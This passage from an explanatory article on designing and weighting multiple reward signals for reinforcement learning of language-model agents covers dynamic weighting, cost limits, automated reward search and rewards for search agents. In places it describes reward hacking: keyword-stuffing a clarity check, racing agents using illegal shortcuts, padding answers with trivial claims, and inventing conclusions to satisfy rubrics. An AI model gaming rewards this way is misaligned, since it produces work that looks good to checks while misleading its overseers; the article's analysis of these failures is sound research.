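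step size × (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ), where Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

The dot stands for multiplying two directions component by component and adding the results. Iᵢ is therefore large when signal i has a steep gradient of its own, or when a step that raises it also raises the others. Putting all the weight on the signal with the largest I would give the biggest immediate increase, but the weights would then lurch from one signal to another. A penalty on large changes leads to a gentler rule:

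new wᵢ = old wᵢ × e^(c·Iᵢ), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

where c sets the speed. Imagine a policy with only two parameters, a correctness gradient of (1, 0) and an approval gradient of (−0.5, 1). The gradients add up to (0.5, 1), so I is 0.5 for correctness and 0.75 for approval. Starting from equal weights with c = 1, the new weights are 0.44 and 0.56. Approval gains weight even though a step towards approval lowers correctness. Nothing in the calculation reflects the retailer's view that correctness matters more, because the sum counts every signal equally.

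In the mathematics experiment, the weight on brevity soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, the method reached 83.6% accuracy at 650 tokens per answer, while three sets of fixed weights reached 83.0% to 83.6% at 831 to 861 tokens. With another algorithm, RLOO, the method shortened answers but reached only 82.0% accuracy, a point below the best fixed weights.

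The GRPO result is less impressive compared with the researchers' earlier runs. For the gradient experiment, they changed the learning-rate schedule and almost turned off clipping. Under the original settings, fixed weights favouring brevity and clarity had already reached 83.7% at 650 tokens, so the training settings apparently mattered about as much as the weights.

The method also takes more computation per step, because it computes a separate gradient for every signal. When He and colleagues timed it on a 3-billion-parameter model with two signals, each step took 344 seconds instead of 119. Lu and colleagues needed fewer steps with GRPO to reach their best versions, about 63 compared with 72 for fixed weights, but at the step times He and colleagues measured, training would still take about two and a half times as long. For two other 8-billion-parameter models, shorter answers were consistently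 less accurate, and Lu and colleagues report that neither of their methods helped much.

Bandit algorithms are an older way to choose weights without comparing gradients. A bandit repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a score, and gradually favours the options that score highest while still trying the others. *DORB* (2020) used one to switch between rewards while training text generators. *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (2024) used one to shift the weights on reflection, fluency and coherence, with "Do Nothing" as a further option. Around round 40 of one run, the coherence weight rose, the other two fell, and the bandit became much more likely to leave the weights unchanged. The developer still has to decide which improvement the bandit's score should measure.

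### Weighting signals by their spread

He and colleagues' method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), needs only the scores that training already produces. For each signal, it divides the standard deviation σ by the mean μ to get the coefficient of variation, CV. The weight of signal k is its share of the total:

wₖ = CVₖ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ), where CVₖ = σₖ / μₖ

The following table adapts one of their examples to the retailer. The agent is already polite, and its politeness scores differ only by chance. It has barely begun to cite the right page, and only rollout A earns credit for that.

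| Rollout | Politeness | Citation | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | +1.73 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 | +1.63 | −0.56 |
| C | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, GRPO favours B because of noise in the politeness score. GDPO also ranks B first, because normalising each signal separately exaggerates the tiny differences in politeness. Under SAW, politeness has a CV of 0.021 / 0.97 = 0.022 and citation has a CV of 0.017 / 0.01 = 1.73. The weights become 0.01 and 0.99, and A gets the highest advantage. (SAW calculates the CV over the whole batch of questions, so this example treats the four rollouts as the batch.)

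He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calling, with one signal for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of whether models call the right tools with the right inputs.

| Model and algorithm | Equal weights (%) | Gradient-based weights (%) | SAW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
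| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |

SAW scored highest in every row, but its gains over equal weights were only 0.98, 0.20, 0.08 and 1.04 points. Each figure is an average of four evaluations, which reduces random variation from testing but not from training. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, so even a small gain could be worthwhile.

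A more basic objection is that a signal's spread measures how much there may be to learn from it, not how much it matters. For a pass-or-fail signal with pass rate p, the CV is √((1 − p)/p). If the agent answers correctly 60% of the time and avoids revealing another customer's address 99% of the time, the CVs are 0.82 and 0.10. SAW then gives privacy only 11% of the weight, although leaking an address in one answer out of a hundred would be a serious failure.

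Noise is also a problem for SAW, which removes noise from signals that have levelled off but gives more weight to noise in any signal that varies a lot. If a judge's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their CV is 0.2, and the judge gets a third of the weight when the only other signal has a CV of 0.4. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 would raise the judge's CV to 0.63 and its share of the weight to 61%.

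He and colleagues account for importance by letting developers multiply each SAW weight by a fixed priority weight. The retailer could give privacy a priority of 10, which would make up for its low CV at first. But if the pass rate then rose from 99% to 99.9%, the CV would drop to 0.03 and privacy would lose about two-thirds of its weight relative to correctness. Priority weights also don't help with a noisy judge unless the developer knows it is noisy. The retailer could find out by having the judge score the same answers twice.

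A model may still perform poorly on a signal that has stopped improving. In the tool-calling runs, SAW moved weight from correctness to format, but the trained models still failed about two-thirds of the test cases. The weights also depend on where a score's scale starts. The correctness score ran from −3 to 3, and SAW first shifts scores with negative values to make them positive, which raises the mean and lowers the CV. He and colleagues acknowledge this effect and note that they tested only two signals at a time.

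*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also reweights advantages according to how far each signal has levelled off. A more cautious design adjusts only the weights on secondary signals. *What to Edit Next* (2026) uses five signals to train a model that suggests further edits to an image. After each batch, a program checks two measures against preset targets: the average length score and the share of suggestion sets with too little variety. It then adjusts only the weights on length and diversity.

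### Raising a weight until the agent meets a limit

Some goals call for a limit rather than endless improvement. The retailer might accept unsupported claims in at most 1% of answers and otherwise care only about correctness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) took this approach to chatbots, with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Let R(θ) be the average reward of a policy with parameters θ, C(θ) its average cost, and d the limit on the cost. The aim is to make R as high as possible while keeping C at or below d. The method of Lagrange multipliers combines the two in one formula, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes as

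L(θ, λ) = R(θ) − λ · (C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ serves as the reward weight on the cost. Training changes θ to raise L, and changes λ to lower it. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(C − d), so lowering L means moving λ in the direction of C − d:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η · (C − d))

where η sets the speed. As long as the policy exceeds the limit, C − d is positive and the weight rises. Once the policy is below the limit, the weight falls, and if it reaches 0 the cost no longer affects training.

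With λ = 0.5, η = 2, a limit of 1% and unsupported claims in 5% of answers, the next weight is 0.5 + 2 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.58. If the share later drops to 0.5%, the weight falls by only 0.01 per update. When the limit is this close to zero, the weight can rise much faster than it can fall, so a period of frequent unsupported claims may leave the agent overcautious for some time.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, updates the logarithm of λ so that the weight stays positive. It also estimates the cost from a moving average and divides the combined loss by 1 + λ so that a large weight doesn't make the whole update larger. These changes don't ensure that the finished model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely that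 is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a fixed penalty instead of a weight adjusted during training.

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared a moving weight with fixed ones in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* They trained models to answer questions about images and wanted fewer errors that people overlook. Most people notice when a model describes a cloudy sky as clear, but few notice when it wrongly describes a boat as wooden. Five volunteers judged each claim within 20 seconds. A wrong answer's score is the share of them who misjudged it, so an error that four of the five missed scores 0.8. The method, DAPO-V, builds on DAPO, a relative of GRPO. It limits the average score and adjusts the multiplier on it after each round.

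Two design details would also matter to the retailer. All the rollouts for a question share the same extra weight, so dividing by their standard deviation would cancel it. Pang and colleagues therefore subtract only the group mean. DAPO discards questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. This would distort an estimate of the average cost, so DAPO-V measures the cost before discarding any questions. Measuring it after discarding them lowered accuracy on the hard-to-spot cases by 2.0 to 8.8 points.

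The table compares DAPO-V to training on correctness alone and to the better of two fixed weights. Each cell shows overall accuracy, then accuracy on the hard-to-spot cases.

| Model | Correctness only (%) | Better fixed weight (%) | DAPO-V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.0 / 44.5 | 73.6 / 50.7 | 72.8 / 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.8 / 58.9 | 78.8 / 60.7 | 78.3 / 64.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 77.3 / 56.8 | 78.5 / 63.8 | 79.0 / 65.1 |

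DAPO-V did best on the hard-to-spot cases, but a fixed weight gave higher overall accuracy on both Qwen models. It isn't clear that changing the weight during training caused the gains. The fixed weights tested went no higher than 1. DAPO-V also capped its multiplier at 1, but then divided it by the share of questions with human judgements. If that share was about two-thirds in training, as in the whole dataset, its penalty could reach about 1.5, and a fixed weight of 1.5 might have done as well.

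The models also did not clearly stay within a cost limit. A limit of 0.10 worked best on validation data, but the three models' average costs on the test set were 0.147, 0.112 and 0.118.

In the human test, ten people looked for mistakes in sentences from LLaVA's image descriptions. They caught 70% of the original model's mistakes, 60% of its mistakes after training on correctness alone, and 77% after DAPO-V. Training on correctness alone had made the model more accurate but its remaining mistakes harder to see.

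### Searching for a whole reward function

All of these methods start with signals that someone has already chosen. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose both the signals and the weights for an agent that drives in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The only description of the goal was "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

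In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions as code, each a weighted sum of simpler components. A filter kept the five that best agreed with earlier preferences between agents, and the researchers trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a Bradley-Terry model turned its choices into a ranking. One of the researchers watched the top agent and wrote comments. The next request to GPT-4o included these comments and the agent's reward function.

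The researchers ran the process ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that experts had designed by hand. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy runs.

| Version | Valid agents | Agents that finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
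| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system with a language model's comments instead of a person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few human comments made a large difference, even though GPT-4.1 was a fairly good judge. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, and those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 preferences to predict clearly better than chance and each run collected at most 40.

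Ma and colleagues also adjusted the weights in the generated functions to match their most successful reward function as closely as possible. The average correlation was then nearly 1, which suggests that GPT-4o kept proposing functions with much the same components but different weights. GPT-4o had set those weights without any tuning, and the researchers leave finding a better way to choose them to future work.

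The method suits a game in which failed agents do no harm. It still takes a lot of time and hardware, because each candidate reward requires another training run. Training one final agent took about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

### Deciding whether new weights are better

A rule that changes the weights needs another measure of success, often called the outer objective. Hypervolume guidance uses scores on the validation set, and the gradient-based method uses the unweighted sum of the signals. A Lagrange multiplier depends on the limit and on the program that counts violations. Each of these can be wrong in the same ways as an ordinary reward.

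Lu and colleagues scored clarity by checking for words such as "first", "second" and "third". One set of REINFORCE runs averaged a perfect clarity score, but a muddled solution containing these words would also pass. Because the same check supplied both the reward and the validation score, adding more of these words would count as progress. When He and colleagues also tested SAW on summarising Reddit posts, the total score out of 20 rose from 18.20 to 18.80 under GRPO. The same Gemini model with the same instructions scored the summaries in training and in the final evaluation, so the gain may partly reflect that model's scoring biases.

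In the racing study, the researchers saw from watching the races that some agents gained an advantage from illegal shortcuts, so they added the limit on time off the track. An automatic search that counted only finishing places and collisions would have ranked these agents higher.

The retailer could easily make such a mistake. Suppose a program tries approval weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and keeps whichever agent customers rate more highly. In the headphones example, a weight of 0.8 ranks a popular wrong answer above the best-supported right one, and the program may well choose that weight. Having staff check a random sample of answers against the returns policy would give the program a better target. But once those checks are used to help set the weights, the agent can learn to exploit errors in them too, so the retailer should test the finished agent on answers that were not used to set the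 weights.

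## Rewarding agents that learn to search

If the support agent tells a customer the wrong return limit, it may have misread the right page or never found it. The rewards described so far depend mostly on the answer, but a search agent also has to learn to search well. Few companies could write out the ideal searches for thousands of questions, but reinforcement learning doesn't require them to. The policy tries its own searches, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

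### How a model learns to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that later researchers often build on. The policy first writes out some reasoning. When it needs information, it writes a query between two markers. The software pauses the policy at the closing marker, runs the query and adds the top three passages to the text. The policy then searches again or gives an answer between another pair of markers. If it does neither, the software inserts a note that the action was incorrect and lets it try again, up to a maximum number of actions.

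The search engine can remain a black box because training uses the reward and the probabilities that the policy gave to its own tokens. It doesn't require calculating how a slightly different query would have changed the results.

A finished rollout mixes text generated by the policy with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Including the passages in the update would train the policy to produce encyclopedia text. Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved tokens, leaving them out of both the update and the KL penalty. The passages stay in the policy's context, so they still affect what it writes next. With a 7-billion-parameter model, masking raised the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 34.3% to 43.1%.

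The reward is exact match and nothing else. The training questions came from Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, and HotpotQA, which has "multi-hop" questions that combine facts from several pages. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues tested it on those two sets and five others:

| Method (7-billion-parameter models) | Average of seven sets (%) | TriviaQA, mostly single facts (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA, several facts (%) |
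|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, one search per question | 30.4 | 58.5 | 23.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6 | 53.9 | 27.3 |
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 63.8 | 38.2 |

The paper reports a 41% relative gain over RAG, or 12.7 percentage points. Some of this gain probably comes from practice at giving short answers in the expected form, since the RAG model had no such training. Training without search raised the score from 18.1% to 27.6%. The best 3-billion-parameter version gained only 6.6 points over RAG, and another barely improved on two multi-hop sets, from 8.0% to 8.8% and from 4.7% to 4.9%.

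The reward has no term for searching, but the 7-billion-parameter model searched more often as training went on, presumably because searching helped it answer correctly. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar system, trained with GRPO and without worked examples of reasoning. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, models learned faster with GRPO than with PPO, but the reward under GRPO collapsed in long runs.

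### What the final answer leaves out

Take four new rollouts of the headphones question, with a reward of 1 for the right limit:

| Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the page on opened audio goods | 14 days | 1 | +1 |
| Three searches about delivery times | 14 days, from memory | 1 | +1 |
| Finds the page on opened audio goods | 28 days | 0 | −1 |
| None | 30 days | 0 | −1 |

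The update encourages the three pointless searches as strongly as the useful one, and it discourages a good search before a misquotation, as in rollout D. These errors should shrink over many rollouts, but models often answer correctly from memory on the question sets that researchers use. On TriviaQA, the model trained without search got 53.9% of the questions right, so on many of them the update can credit a search for an answer that the model could have given without it.

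Often every rollout in a group earns the same reward, which leaves no advantage to learn from. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 41% to 48% of groups when models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were trained with the outcome reward. In about three-fifths of these groups every answer was right, and in most of the others every answer was wrong. A group with only wrong answers may still contain a search that came closer to the right answer than any of the agent's earlier attempts.

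### Paying for good decisions

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for sensible decisions about when to search. The agent writes its reasoning as separate steps, each with or without a search, and a program checks every step.

To check a search, the program gives the query to the policy as an ordinary question, without any passages. If another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges that the reply means the same as the step's conclusion, the search counts as unnecessary. To check a step without a search, GPT-5 mini looks for errors in it. If it finds one, the program assumes that the agent should have searched. The remaining steps are good, and the reward is

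R = (1 − λ_f) · A + λ_f · F + λ_p · A · F · (good steps / all steps)

A is 1 for a right answer and F is 1 for the right format. The main experiments set the format weight λ_f to 0.2 and the bonus weight λ_p to 0.4. A right answer in the right format earns 1.4 if every step was good and 1.2 if half were. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, however well the agent searched.

This is a conditioned reward, like the one that counted brevity only for correct answers. It can distinguish the useful search in the table from the pointless ones, but not the agent that found the right page and misquoted it from the one that never looked. It also adds nothing when every answer is wrong.

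Wu and colleagues tested several versions on a 3-billion-parameter model. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a more lenient test than exact match.

| Bonus | Correct answers (%) | Searches that were unnecessary (%) | Steps without a search that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Weight 0.2 | 59.6 | 5.5 | 44.5 |
| Weight 0.4 | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |
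| Weight 0.6 | 62.5 | 5.2 | 39.0 |
| For avoiding unnecessary searches only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| For avoiding missed searches only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the check for missed searches. Rewarding the agent only for avoiding unnecessary searches made it search too rarely, and accuracy fell slightly. The best weight is less certain, because accuracy barely changed between weights of 0 and 0.2, then rose by 4.5 points at 0.4. Repeated runs would show how much of that rise was due to chance.

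According to the paper's summary, unnecessary searches fell from over 27% to 2.3%, but the higher figure comes from agents in earlier work. The same 7-billion-parameter model trained without the bonus had a rate of 5.2%. With the bonus, the model's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.2%, a more impressive result than the drop in unnecessary searches.

A developer can't choose the bonus weight by looking at the training reward. If three-quarters of the steps are good, a right answer earns 1.3 at a weight of 0.4 and 1.45 at 0.6. An agent trained with the higher weight could therefore earn more reward even if it answers fewer questions correctly.

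The check for unnecessary searches would also work badly for the retailer. If the agent remembers that the general return limit is 30 days, looking it up counts as unnecessary, so training teaches the agent to rely on its memory. That works until the retailer changes the limit. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which never changes.

### Rubrics that carry over between questions

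ARBOR uses a judge to compare how rollouts searched, even when their answers were all correct or all incorrect. To create its rubrics, a language model takes each question with mixed results and compares the agent's best rollout with the worst and with the runner-up, then drafts criteria about the search behaviour that made the difference. The model is instructed to ignore the content of the answer.

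A draft criterion is kept only if its scores differ between the rollouts and tend to be higher for rollouts with better answers. Once enough drafts have accumulated, the language model merges them into criteria that apply to every question. The most frequently used criterion is "Precise Entity-Attribute Targeting with Canonical Framing", which for the retailer would mean searching for "return limit opened headphones" rather than "returns". A program later drops any criterion whose scores no longer differ between rollouts or no longer tend to be higher for better answers.

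At each training step, the judge applies two criteria by comparing pairs of rollouts. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average gives rollout i its score sᵢ. For rollouts in the right format, the reward is

Rᵢ = F1ᵢ + 0.1 × (sᵢ − mean of the group's scores)

where F1ᵢ is the answer's token F1. The program also shrinks negative rubric terms, so that it doesn't punish an acceptable search too harshly for losing to a better one.

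| Model size | Groups with no differences, F1 only (%) | With rubrics (%) | Correct answers, GRPO (%) | Correct answers, ARBOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 44.5 | 30.4 | 55.6 | 59.6 |
| 8 billion | 40.7 | 23.4 | 56.9 | 61.1 |
| 14 billion | 48.0 | 32.5 | 60.8 | 62.8 |

The accuracy figures come from a language model that judged the final answers on four multi-hop datasets. Gains in exact match were smaller, at 1.5 to 2.0 points. The same model also drafted the rubrics and compared the rollouts, so it may have favoured agents trained to match its preferences. Liu and colleagues checked this with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found the same trend.

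Keeping the criteria seems to improve scores, since a version that discarded each rubric after one use scored 1.0 to 2.7 points lower. Another version used a fixed rubric for each question, written from the reference answer. With the largest model, it scored 4.1 points lower than GRPO with no rubric.

A weight of 0.1 worked best of the four the researchers tried, but it doesn't always limit the judge's influence to a tenth. When all the F1 scores in a group are identical, GRPO cancels the weight, as it did with the weight on Agent-RRM's score, and the policy learns only from the judge's score for search quality.

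### Scoring one search at a time

A score for a whole rollout still gives its best and worst queries the same credit. *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) scores each query separately. In one of the paper's examples, an agent needs the birth date of the actor Kevin McCarthy. It searches for "Kevin McCarthy birth date", finds the American politician instead, and concludes that there is no answer. Adding "actor" to the query finds the actor.

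Their system gives every query two scores. The novelty score is 0 if too many of the retrieved documents had appeared in earlier searches, and 1 otherwise. For the usefulness score, a model is given the question, the reference answer and the rollout so far. It outputs 1 if the search was necessary and the results contained what the agent was looking for. The model also explains its score. If the query is poor, that explanation goes into another prompt for rewriting it, and the agent continues from the new results.

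The agent first learns to imitate rollouts with correct answers and good queries. It then trains with DPO on pairs that include rewritten searches, and finally with reinforcement learning, where the query scores are part of the reward. Wen and colleagues report that this method outperformed all their baselines overall on four sets of factual questions and two web-browsing tasks.

The usefulness score has a drawback for the retailer. If a customer asks about a service that the company's documents don't mention, the agent should search before saying so, but that search may score 0 because it finds nothing.

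In *Evaluate-as-Action* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent must follow each search with a short comment on the results and a score from 0 to 10. The software then returns one of three fixed messages based only on the score, without reading the comment or the documents. For a low score, the message advises the agent to ignore the results and rephrase the query. For a middling score, it suggests a more targeted search, and for a high score, it tells the agent to rely on what it found.

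Training rewards the F1 of the final answer, so the agent can't earn more simply by praising its own searches. The scores instead change the size of the update for each part of the rollout:

adjusted advantage = A × (1 + λ · z), where λ = 0.1 + 0.4 × score / 10

A is the rollout's usual advantage, and z is how many standard deviations the score is above or below the rollout's average. A lower limit keeps the bracket positive. If an agent scores two searches 2 and 8, their z values are −1 and +1, and the brackets are 0.82 and 1.42. When the answer is right, the search with the higher score gets more of the credit.

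When the answer is wrong, that search also receives a larger penalty. Shu and colleagues see this as a benefit because it discourages misplaced confidence. But if the agent correctly recognises a good page and then misquotes it, the adjustment penalises the good search even more than GRPO would. The adjustment also can't help when all the rollouts earn the same reward, because their advantages are zero and it leaves them at zero.

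With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method gave exactly matching answers to 41.0% of multi-hop questions. Removing the adjusted advantage lowered this to 39.8%, and also removing the evaluation step, in which the agent stops to assess the results, lowered it to 33.5%. The evaluation step therefore accounts for most of the gain. In a separate test of the adjustment's strength, the same settings gave 40.1%, so the adjustment may have contributed little or nothing.

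The agent also needed 2,000 example rollouts before reinforcement learning, and reached only 17.1% without them. Shu and colleagues' comparison with other systems is less reliable than these internal tests. They state that every system used the same retriever, but their Search-R1 scores match those that Jin and colleagues obtained with a different retriever.

### Giving credit to the search that earned it

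*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of what evidence should earn credit from the choice of which tokens should receive it. The other methods make these two choices together.

The dataset has 14,000 questions built from facts in Wikipedia, and it lists the passages needed to answer each one. This lets a program measure coverage, the share of the required facts that the agent has found. Suppose a customer asks whether she can still return the item in her last order. The agent needs the order record, which shows that she bought headphones, the product page, which classes headphones as audio goods, and the returns page for audio goods. If it has found only the order record and the returns page, its coverage is 2/3.

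A stricter measure counts a document only once the agent has everything that leads up to it. Until the agent finds the product page, it can't know that the returns page applies, so its coverage is 1/3. Finding the product page raises coverage to 1. A third measure, answer match, checks whether any retrieved document contains the reference answer. It doesn't need a record of the required passages, but it might count an unrelated page about delivery that contains "14 days".

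Under each measure, a search earns the increase it brings, so finding the same page twice earns nothing. Training can add this credit to the reward for the whole rollout:

R = F1 + 0.25 × (sum of the increases)

GRPO then gives every token the policy wrote the same advantage, including those in searches that found nothing. Alternatively, training can leave the reward alone and add credit only to the tokens of the query:

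query advantage = A + 0.5 × (L / Q) × z

Here A is the usual advantage, Q is the number of tokens in the query, and L is the number of tokens in the whole tool call, which includes some formatting. z measures, in standard deviations, how the increase from this search compares with the increase from the same-numbered search in other rollouts.

Suppose two of five rollouts have right answers. In one of the other three, the second search finds a new page, but the agent then misquotes it. No other rollout finds anything new at that point. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.73. The second search has a z of 1.79, so its query would get −0.73 + 0.5 × 1.79 = +0.16 even if L and Q were equal. Training can therefore encourage the search and discourage the misquotation in the same rollout, which none of the other methods does.

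Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each combination. These are average F1 scores over about 3,200 questions from seven sets:

| What earns credit | Credit to the whole rollout | Credit to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage in the right order | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Training on the final answer alone scored 51.25. Adding credit to the whole rollout raised the score by about 1.5 points under every measure. The choice of measure mattered more when the credit went to individual searches, with a gain of 3.1 points for plain coverage and only 1.7 for the stricter version. With this number of questions, differences of less than a point could easily be chance. An earlier study by Jin and others found only limited gains from intermediate retrieval rewards, which fits the small gains from whole-rollout credit.

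Huang and colleagues tested whether the credit had to go to the right search by shuffling credit between rollouts. The coverage score fell from 54.34 to 52.22, and answer match fell from 53.51 to 50.39, which is lower than with training on the answer alone. However, per-search credit also changed the strength of the updates, and they acknowledge that they didn't match update strength across methods.

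When they gave per-search credit only in groups whose answers all had the same F1, coverage scored 52.07, compared with 54.02 when they gave it only in the other groups. Providing a signal in groups that had none, the main argument for ARBOR, was therefore the smaller part of the benefit here. The stricter coverage measure also found a difference in fewer of these groups, 63 of a sample of 332 (19%), compared with 32% to 42% for ARBOR's judge. The two results come from different models and questions, but a judge can nearly always rank one search above another, whereas a coverage score changes only if the agent finds a required passage.

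On 1,200 further questions, per-search credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%, while searches per question rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. Given the same amount of evidence, however, the agent's answers were not consistently better, so it had learned to find more of the right pages but had not clearly improved at reading them. The retailer could build a similar reward by having staff mark which pages answer a sample of past questions, but it would need another signal for answers that misstate those pages.

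### The price of a search

Each search takes time and money, so a developer may want to subtract a penalty c from the reward for each one. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an extra search increases the expected reward only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than c. With c at 0.05, an agent should search if the results would raise that chance from 60% to 90%, but not from 97% to 99%. With c at 0.4, it should skip both searches. With c at 0, it has no reason to skip any search that might help even slightly.

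GRPO makes the search penalty harder to control. Suppose four rollouts make 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches, and all four answers are wrong. Their rewards then differ only in the search penalty, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages are the same whether the penalty per search, c, is 0.1 or 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is proportional to c. A tiny penalty can therefore train the agent to stop searching on the hardest questions, where it most needs to search.

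Penalizing searches only when the answer is right avoids this. In groups where every answer is right, training will still push the agent at full strength toward the fewest searches. This saves money on questions about stable facts, but for questions about the retailer's policies it has the same drawback as HiPRAG's check for unnecessary searches. One way around this would be to penalize only searches after the first.

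Wu and colleagues warn that penalizing the number of searches can make a model stop searching even when it needs to. Results from their agent show that a direct penalty may be unnecessary. With the bonus for good steps, the 3-billion-parameter model made 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1 under the same conditions, and answered more questions correctly.

### From short answers to research reports

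Nearly all these experiments use short factual questions and models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Most also use a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which the models have probably seen in training. ARBOR searched the web through Google, and SmartSearch included two web tasks, but their main tests had short reference answers.

The retailer's task is fairly close to this, because it has a limited set of documents and staff can work out the right answer to most questions. A research report on, say, why customers return headphones has no single right answer, no complete list of required sources and no obvious point at which to stop searching.

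All of these methods depend on a reference answer. HiPRAG gives its bonus only for right answers, and Shu and colleagues multiply an advantage computed from F1. SmartSearch shows the reference to its judge, and Huang and colleagues know which passages each question needs. ARBOR relies on a reference least, because its judge compares only the searching, but it keeps a criterion only if that criterion is associated with a high F1. For a long report, a developer would need another trusted score in place of F1.

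Rubrics are the most likely candidate for rewarding agents that learn to search. Liu and colleagues cite DR Tulu, which applies reinforcement learning to deep research with rubrics that change during training. They note that such systems keep their criteria current but don't share them between questions. In a system of this kind, the rubric has to cover both the report and the work behind it. Many of the generated rubrics in Qin and colleagues' tests required a firm conclusion that the sources couldn't support. If an agent is trained with such a rubric, it can raise its reward by inventing the conclusion but not by searching better.

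## Scoring answers against retrieved evidence

A research report has no reference answer, but a program can still check its claims. After the rollout ends, the scorer itself retrieves documents and checks the answer against them. The reward therefore requires documents that the developer trusts, but no human rater.

### From claims to a reward

VeriScore, a common version of this method, first has a language model split the answer into separate claims that a document could confirm or contradict. A search fetches passages for each claim, and a model judges whether they support it. VeriScore counts a claim as either supported or unsupported, but *From Verdict to Process* (2026) describes a verifier with four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. The last step turns the verdicts into a number.

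Suppose the support agent writes, "You bought the headphones 20 days ago, and opened audio goods have a 14-day return limit. They do have a two-year warranty, and our repair desk replies within a day."

| Claim | What the retailer's documents contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She bought the headphones 20 days ago | An order record with that date | Supported |
| Opened audio goods have a 14-day limit | A returns page with that limit | Supported |
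| The warranty lasts two years | A warranty page that gives one year | Refuted |
| The repair desk replies within a day | Nothing about reply times | Not enough evidence |

A fractional reward is the share of claims that the documents support, here 2/4 = 0.5. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 or 0 for the whole answer. A strict version requires support for every claim, and a lenient one requires only that no claim is refuted. This answer gets 0 from both. The next table shows what happens if the agent changes it:

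| Version of the answer | Share supported | Every claim supported | No claim refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Warranty corrected to one year | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Original plus four trivial truths, such as "We sell headphones" | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| First two claims only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | Undefined | 1 | 1 |

The fractional reward gives the same score for padding the answer as for correcting the mistake. All three rewards give the full score to an answer that leaves out the warranty, although a warranty repair may be the customer's best remaining option.

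All-or-nothing rewards also favour short answers when the agent is careful. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of failing the check, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with twenty passes 36%. The expected fractional reward is 0.95 for both.

Checking every claim takes a lot of computation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an average of about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens for one VeriScore reward. Computing the reward took almost four minutes when the steps ran one after another and 11 seconds when they ran in parallel.

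### Training on the share of supported claims

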